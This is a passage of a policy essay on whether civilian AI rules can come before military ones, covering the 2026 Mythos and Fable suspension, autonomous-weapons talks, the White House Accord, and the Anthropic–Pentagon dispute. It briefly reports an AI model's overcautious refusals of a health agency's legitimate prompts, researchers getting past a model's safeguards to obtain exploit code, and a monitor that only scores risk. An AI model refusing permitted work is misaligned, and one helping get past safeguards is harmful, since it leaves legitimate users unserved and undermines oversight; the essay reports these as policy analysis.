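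The record on timing is more mixed than Sullivan suggests. Civilians were often first to use AI for office work. BBVA, for example, announced its company-wide use of ChatGPT more than eight months before the Pentagon opened ChatGPT Mil. Private investors also put $285.9 billion into US AI in a single year, much of it into companies that compete with one another. That makes it hard to believe Sullivan's claim that no business would tolerate the losses the Pentagon risks by giving four competing AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

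His argument is much stronger for targeting and military operations. The US military reportedly used Claude as it began operations in Iran in February 2026, less than a day after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk. A company trained the model, but the military may have been the first to rely on it where mistakes could kill people. Rules for developers could have made the model more reliable, but would not have determined whether it was reliable enough for military operations.

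### How Mythos and Fable became a security matter

A government may also take away a company's lead by classifying or requisitioning its research, or by taking over the firm. The US government has not done this to a frontier developer, but its treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows how quickly a commercial product can become a matter of national security.

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because it thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous for a wider release. When it proposed adding about 70 more, the White House objected, according to an unnamed official cited by Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The reasons were security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

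On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and lets the NSA director decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section establishing it authorises mandatory licensing.

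A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

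The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but if the claim is right, the government withdrew the model over an ability that was already widely available.

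The US government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5, according to Gold's *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model that sparked cybersecurity* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said it had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) links the government's closer scrutiny to fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such models.

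This episode supports the claim that dangerous capabilities appear first in companies. Anthropic had built the model, and the government learned of the weakness from another company. The government left the model with Anthropic, which repaired the safeguards itself and had the model back on sale in less than three weeks.

But Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing. Officials could then learn of a dangerous capability before the public does, though still after the company.

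The restrictions also affected the public more than the state. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that government agencies were among those that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Ordinary customers still had no access to Fable 5 at that point. A government that treats a model as a security matter may keep it from foreigners and the public while still using it itself.

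Supporters of civilian rules can take some encouragement from the government's speed, since it stopped a company's most advanced product in three days. However, it did so without published criteria. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute.

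It is also unclear whether export law covers a case like this. Reddie explains that export controls normally apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border, but Anthropic's models stayed on servers and foreign customers only sent them questions. The government appears to have relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States. Whether that covers using a chatbot is still disputed. Reddie mentions arms export rules as another possible authority, but to use them the government would have to treat a product on general sale as if it were a weapon.

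## The argument that civilian rules can be agreed sooner than military ones

Regulating companies first could make sense even if armies are the most dangerous users of AI, provided that civilian rules are much easier to agree on. Trager and colleagues think they are. They argued in 2023 that states could already agree on some international rules for civilian AI, because every leading AI state was discussing how to regulate its own companies and could extend that work abroad. They wrote that arms control is difficult, slow and often unsuccessful.

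More than three years later, military agreements have come about as slowly as predicted. Civilian rules have come faster within some countries and the EU, but the leading powers have agreed on very little with one another.

The claim about arms control may also apply to treaties in general. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, a study by Steven Hoffman and others that Trager and colleagues cite, found that agreements tied to trade were much more likely to succeed. If that is right, civilian AI agreements are promising because states can tie them to trade, and a civilian treaty without that tie might do no better than a military one.

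### Why a trade rule is easier than a military limit

A common rule for companies can leave every country better off. Governments want AI products to be safe and their companies to be able to sell abroad. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than a different set in each country, and those under strict regulators don't want to compete against foreign firms held to looser rules. A disaster anywhere could also turn investors and the public against the whole industry, as accidents did with nuclear power.

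A military limit that makes one side safer may make its rival less safe. A country that kept the limit while its rival secretly broke it could lose a war.

The table below is an illustration with hypothetical numbers. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to accept a rule, and each ranks the four possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Under the civilian rule, a country that accepts the rule closes its market to AI products from a country that refuses it.

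| Who accepts the rule | Civilian trade rule | Military limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |
| Only A | A: 1, B: 2 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| Only B | A: 2, B: 1 | A: 4, B: 1 |
| Neither | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B accepts the civilian rule, A does better by accepting it too (4 rather than 2), because its companies would otherwise lose B's market. If B refuses, A does better by refusing (3 rather than 1), because its companies would otherwise bear the cost of the rule alone. Both countries want the agreement, but each needs some confidence that the other will join.

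A does better by refusing the military limit, whether or not B accepts it. If B accepts, A gains an advantage by refusing (4 rather than 3). If B refuses, A avoids falling behind by refusing too (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both kept the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Asia Financial reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used the same term in February 2026 for the position of governments that want to restrict military AI but fear that they would limit themselves more than their adversaries would.

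Good inspections could change the military rankings. If A could detect cheating quickly and respond in kind, B would gain little by cheating and might come to prefer a limit that both sides kept, which would make the military limit much like the trade rule.

The table probably makes accepting a civilian rule unilaterally look worse than it is. The EU adopted its AI Act without waiting for the United States or China. A large market can do this because its rules protect its own public immediately, and foreign companies must follow them to sell there.

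More seriously, the civilian column assumes that governments see commercial AI mainly as something to trade, and President Trump does not seem to. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he said in September 2026, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," using his administration's new name for AI, and added that there would probably be no second place. A government that believes this about commercial AI will rank the results in the same order as in the military column, so civilian rules lose most of their advantage.

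### An organisation that certifies countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), modelled on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and controlling money laundering. It would certify countries rather than companies, and to earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt the IAIO's minimum safety standards in its own law and show that its regulators could enforce them.

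The standards could require each country to license three things:

- AI models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold that California later chose
- the companies that train large models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies

Members of the IAIO would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. The IAIO itself would have no power to punish anyone. If France were a member, for example, a company in an uncertified country could not sell diagnostic software to a French hospital, however safe the software was. The company would have a strong reason to press its own government for better regulation. Members could also refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries.

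In a stricter version, a country would have to write the import bar into its own law before it could get a certificate. Trager and colleagues like this because punishing violators usually takes political effort, which each government is tempted to leave to others. Here the punishment would be automatic, and a government would have to make an effort to stop it. However, they admit that such an agreement would be harder to start, and that if one or more large markets left, many others could follow.

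Under the scheme, governments inspect their own companies unless they ask the IAIO to do it. This keeps trade secrets within each country. A central body that examined the best models directly would learn how to build them, and other states might try to obtain that knowledge from it.

The import bar would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can stop a ship or an aircraft, but they can't easily tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a tractor. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also concede that the great powers' interests differ more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power, and suggest that a small group of states might have to start the scheme.

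### Why the import bar would not move an army

The import bar works by threatening companies with the loss of a market. An army is funded by its own government, not by sales of its targeting software abroad, so a foreign boycott would do little to reduce its funding. A bar on chip exports could hurt it more, but a government short of chips would probably supply its army first.

In principle, the IAIO could withdraw a country's certificate because of what its army did, which would hurt the country's companies. But someone would first have to find out what the army was doing, and governments tend to accept large economic losses when they believe their security is at stake.

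A scheme for military AI also could not rely on national inspectors. A government can be a fairly credible inspector of a company, because it has its own reasons to want the company's products to be safe. If it inspected its own army, it would be checking itself, and its rivals would have little reason to believe the results.

### The military talks since 2014

States have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and a group of government experts has led the work since 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that by 2019 the group had agreed that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support has also grown for a two-part rule, which would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict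 the rest.

In 2025 the experts still had not agreed on a definition of the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the talks to cover only "lethal" systems. Most states wanted to drop the word because it might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. States also disagreed about what such a weapon does. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, while most others thought selecting and engaging were enough. The three countries replied that this broader definition might include ordinary guided missiles.

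These arguments are about wording, but Bruun and colleagues think they reflect states' interests in how much a future agreement will cover. The slow pace of the talks has not helped either, with the experts meeting for only ten days in 2025.

The convention's consensus rule lets a single member block a proposal, but in the UN General Assembly a majority is enough. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution that urged the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier.

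On the same day the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on other military uses of AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against that one too. Governments seem to have thought less about these uses than about autonomous weapons. Only 31 states replied when the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI in general, compared with 73 that had replied about autonomous weapons a year before.

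Some governments have tried to make progress outside the UN, at a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed modest, non-binding texts at the first two summits, in 2023 and 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

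The text in Spain had no legal force either. It set out 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable because the policies had become more concrete. Tension between the United States and its European allies also discouraged some from signing. The fall in signatures partly reflects that year's diplomacy, but it also suggests that some earlier support depended on the text being vague.

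The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 also scheduled three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva for June 2026, open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as states. The Assembly asked participants to share their views on the secretary-general's report but gave them no mandate to draft rules. After more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, discussion of the rest of military AI was therefore still at an early stage.

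### The review conference of November 2026

By the time their mandate ended in 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument for autonomous weapons, but not on whether it would be legally binding, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate one. The next step was up to the convention's members, who met in Geneva on 16 November for a review conference.

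In September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had already reported that diplomats doubted the autonomous weapons talks would produce an agreement. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against.

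Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the conference's procedure, and the talks ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The compromise gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop the instrument. They will also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention or something weaker.

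Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. According to Anews, the Red Cross regretted that the members had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts can now work on an actual instrument, but António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding one by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, explained the result by saying, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

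The record supports Trager and colleagues' claim that arms control is slow, but the obstacle has been a handful of military powers, which have been able to hold up a large majority of states. That majority could probably finish sooner by moving the talks to the General Assembly or negotiating a treaty outside the UN, as states did with landmines and cluster munitions. The treaty would not bind the countries that stayed out, though, and these would probably include some of the leading makers of AI weapons.

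### Why military software is hard to check

An agreement that included the military powers would be hard to verify. A weapon's autonomy depends on how it behaves, which may not be visible from outside. Two drones can look identical and carry the same camera and explosive, even though only one waits for an operator to approve each strike. The only difference between them may be a software setting.

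An inspector could examine a drone in peacetime and find the approval step in place, but the army could remove that step with a software update the night before a war. Missile silos are easier to monitor because they take a long time to build and satellites can see them.

Software is also easy to hide. An AI model is a digital file that anyone with access can copy exactly and carry on an ordinary storage device. A country could delete a banned model in front of inspectors and keep another copy. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so inspectors who watched large data centres might notice the training of a new model but miss the use of an existing one in the field.

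Even after an attack, outsiders may not know whether a human approved it. To find out, they might need the weapon's code and its records of the operation. No army would willingly hand these over, because an enemy that knew how a weapon recognised its targets could learn how to deceive it. States have reason to worry that inspections could leak such information. Trager and colleagues write that some countries are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets.

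But verification does not seem to have delayed the talks on autonomous weapons so far. The disagreements Bruun and colleagues describe are about definitions, existing law and the form of an agreement. States could also agree on a rule without inspections and investigate suspected violations afterwards, as they do with much of the law of war. Such a rule would be weaker, but it might still restrain armies that care about their reputation or train their officers to follow the law.

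### What became of the civilian plan

Trager and colleagues wanted a world summit to set milestones for the civilian regime, and states to agree on the regime's structure within six months of it. The safety standards could come later. The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea held the second in Seoul six months later, in May 2024. By then, states had not agreed on an International AI Organization (IAIO).

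At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised to write frontier safety frameworks, which are internal policies for identifying and limiting the most severe risks from their models. These promises may well have improved safety, but they created no international standards that countries had to meet.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, moved further from the plan. France, which organised it with India, renamed it the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to access, jobs and sustainability. Some researchers welcomed this because they thought the earlier meetings had neglected the present harms of AI. Others complained that the programme gave companies no clear opportunity to report on the promises they had made in Seoul. Sixty-two states, including China, signed the final declaration, but the United States and the UK refused.

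States at the UN adopted the August 2025 resolution on civilian AI without a vote, whereas the United States and Russia opposed the two resolutions on military AI four months later. But the United States soon rejected the yearly Dialogue that the civilian resolution had created. American diplomats argued in the Security Council that global governance would stifle innovation, and they stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day.

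China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but the wider plan it published in July 2025 is mostly about cooperation and helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. It does not resemble a system in which countries lose access to markets if they regulate badly.

The best international evidence that states can agree on civilian rules sooner than military ones is the Council of Europe's convention on AI. States finished its text in 2024, while negotiators on autonomous weapons were still arguing about definitions. But the convention protects human rights and democracy only in general terms, and it has no import ban to pressure reluctant countries into joining.

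Trager and colleagues were right that domestic regulation was coming in some places. The EU passed its AI Act about three years after proposing it, though the European Commission later moved to simplify the Act and slow its implementation. But they were too optimistic about domestic rules leading to international ones. This did not happen naturally, and the United States, which has the leading AI companies, has been among the countries most reluctant to agree to any international rules.

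### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control over their frontier models:

- internal controls to monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to check that those controls work
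- an independent external auditor
- a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links one of the Accord's promises, to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, to the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. Governments and companies can evidently agree quickly after a scare, at least if the agreement is voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but there are no penalties for breaking it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that it also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump's administration has since given the companies until 31 December to hire their auditors.

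The Accord does not cover military use as such. Its commitments, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), mention cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats but not military customers. They apply to training as well as deployment, so a company that kept them would monitor even a model it later sold to the Pentagon. Trump also signed the Accord, but only the companies made promises, and he did not commit the armed forces to controls or outside audits.

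The Trump administration deals with military AI separately, and has mostly tried to speed it up. Trump signed a memorandum to accelerate AI "across intelligence and warfighting domains" in the same week of June 2026 as his order on voluntary tests of companies' models (Reuters, *US says it will speed development and use of AI*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum says that the Pentagon's agreements to run companies' models on classified networks make the US military "the premier AI-enabled fighting force". The White House also stressed that nobody should use the technology for unlawful surveillance, but the memorandum's main purpose is faster adoption.

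### Three American proposals

Congress has been slow as well. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Senator John Hickenlooper said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that there had been too little progress since Democrats formed a working group on AI three years earlier.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

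| Proposal | Main difference | What would decide its effect on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Whether the regulator may evaluate models made for the military |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Whether supplying a model only to the Pentagon counts as a release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies | Whether they may examine military versions |

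These main features do not settle whether any of the proposals would cover defence uses. All would probably affect a general model that a company sold to both banks and the Pentagon, because the company would have to deal with the regulator before the public could use it. But the MONITOR Act might not apply at all to a model made only for the military if lawmakers defined release as making a model available to the public. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act might see such a model during development, unless Congress exempted classified work.

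A commerce department is also unlikely to supervise the military. It would need clear authority from Congress to inspect a model the Pentagon had trained for itself, or to tell commanders how they could use a model they had bought. The power to block the release of a dangerous model does not include the power to decide whether soldiers may rely on it to choose targets.

The chances of a federal law have improved. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Republican senator Ted Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk.

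But Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes and overriding a veto takes 67, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to pass a strong law, and at least 11 if the president vetoed it.

### Where civilian rules have come sooner

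Civilian rules have come sooner where one government, or a bloc like the EU, could make them without a rival's consent. The EU, China and several American states now have binding rules for AI companies. California, for example, has a frontier AI law, although there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments could also restrain their own armies without a rival's consent, but most fear that they would fall behind. The progress on civilian rules is good evidence for Trager and colleagues' advice not to wait for arms control.

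The United States, China and Russia so far have no binding agreement with one another on civilian or military AI. Trager and colleagues expected civilian rules to be easier to agree on because they could benefit everyone, but the US government has been about as suspicious of international rules for companies as of limits on its weapons. An IAIO without the United States could still put pressure on American companies that wanted to sell to its members. To do so, it would need a large group of members willing to turn away the most capable AI models, and no such group has formed.

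Even within the United States, civilian rules may not arrive much before military ones. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, the same year the experts in Geneva are due to recommend whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding.

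## Whether rules for companies also restrain armed forces

Trager and colleagues expect the regulation of civilian AI to be "an important first step" toward regulating military AI. If they are right, a law that exempts armed forces could still make military AI safer, and governments would lose less by postponing military rules. Years of work on civilian rules could have no effect on military AI if they are wrong.

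Advocates of regulating civilian AI first give three reasons why civilian rules could have spillovers, meaning effects on military systems that the rules do not formally cover. Armies build on civilian technology, so they would buy products that regulators had already made safer. Civilian safety rules could also become the standard that people expect military systems to meet. Finally, regulators could try out monitoring methods on companies before states use them on one another's armies.

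### Buying a model from a regulated company

Suppose a law requires a developer to test a new model for dangerous behaviour, fix what it finds and report serious incidents. An army then buys the model. The law makes the army's system safer only if the improvements remain after all the changes the developer and the army make to the model between training and use.

The best public account of what happens in between comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025, as a separate group of models for national security users.

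Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes stop it, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of these protections. Anthropic trains these models too, but their monitor only scores the risk of each prompt and cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

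A separate government version can also refuse fewer requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial model. Anthropic treated this as a fault and worked with the agency to fix it. That was sensible for people who study diseases, but it shows how readily a supplier will relax a safeguard for a government customer it trusts.

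Other civilian duties stop working once a developer has delivered a model to the military. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts and might never learn that an incident had happened. It also can't alter or shut down a model the Pentagon already has, so to change anything it has to train a replacement. If a regulator ordered Anthropic to correct a dangerous fault, a bank could have the corrected model as soon as it was ready, but the army would keep using the faulty one until the Pentagon had tested and accepted the replacement.

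The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers do that testing themselves, without supervision from Anthropic. Their tests may well be stricter than a civilian regulator's, since soldiers' lives can depend on the results, but a civilian regulator has no way to find out.

An army can also fine-tune a model (train it further on its own data), which can weaken behaviour the developer trained in. A law like California's may still apply to the result if the developer does the fine-tuning, but it almost certainly doesn't if the army does it on its own machines. When a defence ministry trains a model from scratch, there is no regulated supplier.

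When armies buy AI from regulated companies, civilian rules are likely to help most with preventing accidents and loss of control. A company that has learned how to stop a model from deceiving its testers has no reason to leave that out of the military version, and no army wants a model that ignores orders. The rules help much less with preventing deliberate harm, because the army may be paying for what the civilian rule was meant to prevent.

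### The worry that civilian rules will hamper defence

Some people in the defence sector expect civilian rules to affect them and are unhappy about it. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025) warns that military exemptions are "porous" at best when a technology is dual-use. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published the study, and PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence and intelligence agencies, sponsored it.

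Cheverton thinks civilian rules could change which products are on the market, raise the cost of military systems, or lead courts to limit what armed forces may do. For example, restrictions on police use of AI would shrink the market for surveillance tools, which could make them more expensive for intelligence agencies. Privacy and copyright law could reduce the data available for training. An enemy could use a register of civilian models to learn what a military tool is built on. She accepts that the law of armed conflict, not domestic law, covers military operations, but thinks judges could still apply civilian liability law to armed forces' other activities.

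If she is right, exemptions do not fully insulate armies, as Trager and colleagues hoped. But most of these effects would make military AI scarcer or more expensive, not safer. An intelligence agency could still use face recognition if it had to pay more for it. The effects are also only possibilities, raised in a study whose sponsor would benefit from lighter rules.

Cheverton advises companies and defence officials to take part in the debate over civilian regulation. Many of them would presumably argue for weaker rules on the general-purpose models they buy. Spillover could then work against supporters of civilian rules, because the more those rules affect armies, the more reason armies have to oppose them.

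### Civilian standards as the expected standard

Cheverton is more supportive of technical standards. She wants military standards to match civilian ones as far as possible, because this would cut costs and let allied systems work together. For instance, military and civilian aircraft that share airspace both benefit if their AI meets equivalent safety standards.

This suggests how a civilian standard could become a military one without any law requiring it. Suppliers build to the civilian standard because most of their customers want it. Procurement officers then ask for the same standard because writing their own would be slow and expensive. After some years, an officer would have to justify buying a system that failed it.

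Something similar has happened with security. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the agency that buys for the civilian government jointly approved Claude under FedRAMP, the US government's common programme for checking cloud services. Claude was also cleared for the Pentagon's own levels of sensitive but unclassified work. FedRAMP is a condition for selling to the government rather than a law for every company, but it shows that armed forces will share a civilian standard when it gives them something they want.

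Armed forces are less willing to accept standards that limit what they can do. The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, has a section on responsible AI subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". A department with this policy might still want reliable models, but it is unlikely to adopt a civilian rule about which requests a model should refuse.

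Legislators and journalists could press an army to explain why it accepts an error rate that a hospital would not, but only if they knew the army's error rate.

### Trying out monitoring on companies

A government can order a company to cooperate with inspectors, so companies are the obvious place to develop monitoring methods. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique identity number for each chip. If regulators ran one for several years, they would learn how often chips go missing and how to detect false entries. Negotiators on military AI would then have a tested tool to start from.

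Civilian regulation has so far produced little experience to pass on to armed forces. The outside audits that companies promised in the White House Accord have barely begun. The NSA, a military agency, has a leading role in the voluntary American scheme for testing how well civilian models can hack.

Inspectors would still need access, however good their methods were. Even the company that built Claude Gov, for example, does not receive the risk scores from the model's monitor. Trager and colleagues point out that some tests require knowledge of a model's internal workings and training environment. An army could refuse to provide this even if it knew exactly how. Experience with companies may therefore remove one excuse for not having a military agreement, which is that nobody knows how to check it, but it will not make states want an agreement.

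### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier could hold a military to limits the supplier had set. Most of the facts are undisputed, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California set them out at length in its August order.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon did not treat either limit as a security risk.

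The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping those two. From 4 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, negotiated by email and exchanged draft wording.

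Amodei objected to autonomous warfare largely on technical grounds. From the company's training and tests, he did not think Claude could do it reliably, and mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans very well. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

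The Pentagon objected to a company imposing limits on it beyond those in law. Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at the meeting on 4 December, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. He also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Having to call a company during an attack would be a real problem for a commander, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

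Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the other that the military needed it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

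On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

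The designation rested on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*) and did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

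The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing the company for its public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build Claude to block authorised work |
| Effect | Held the wider bans and one designation unlawful | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

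By August the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a model the Pentagon was already running. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That test is fairly broad, since every developer trains its own models. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

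Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the request's supporters included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

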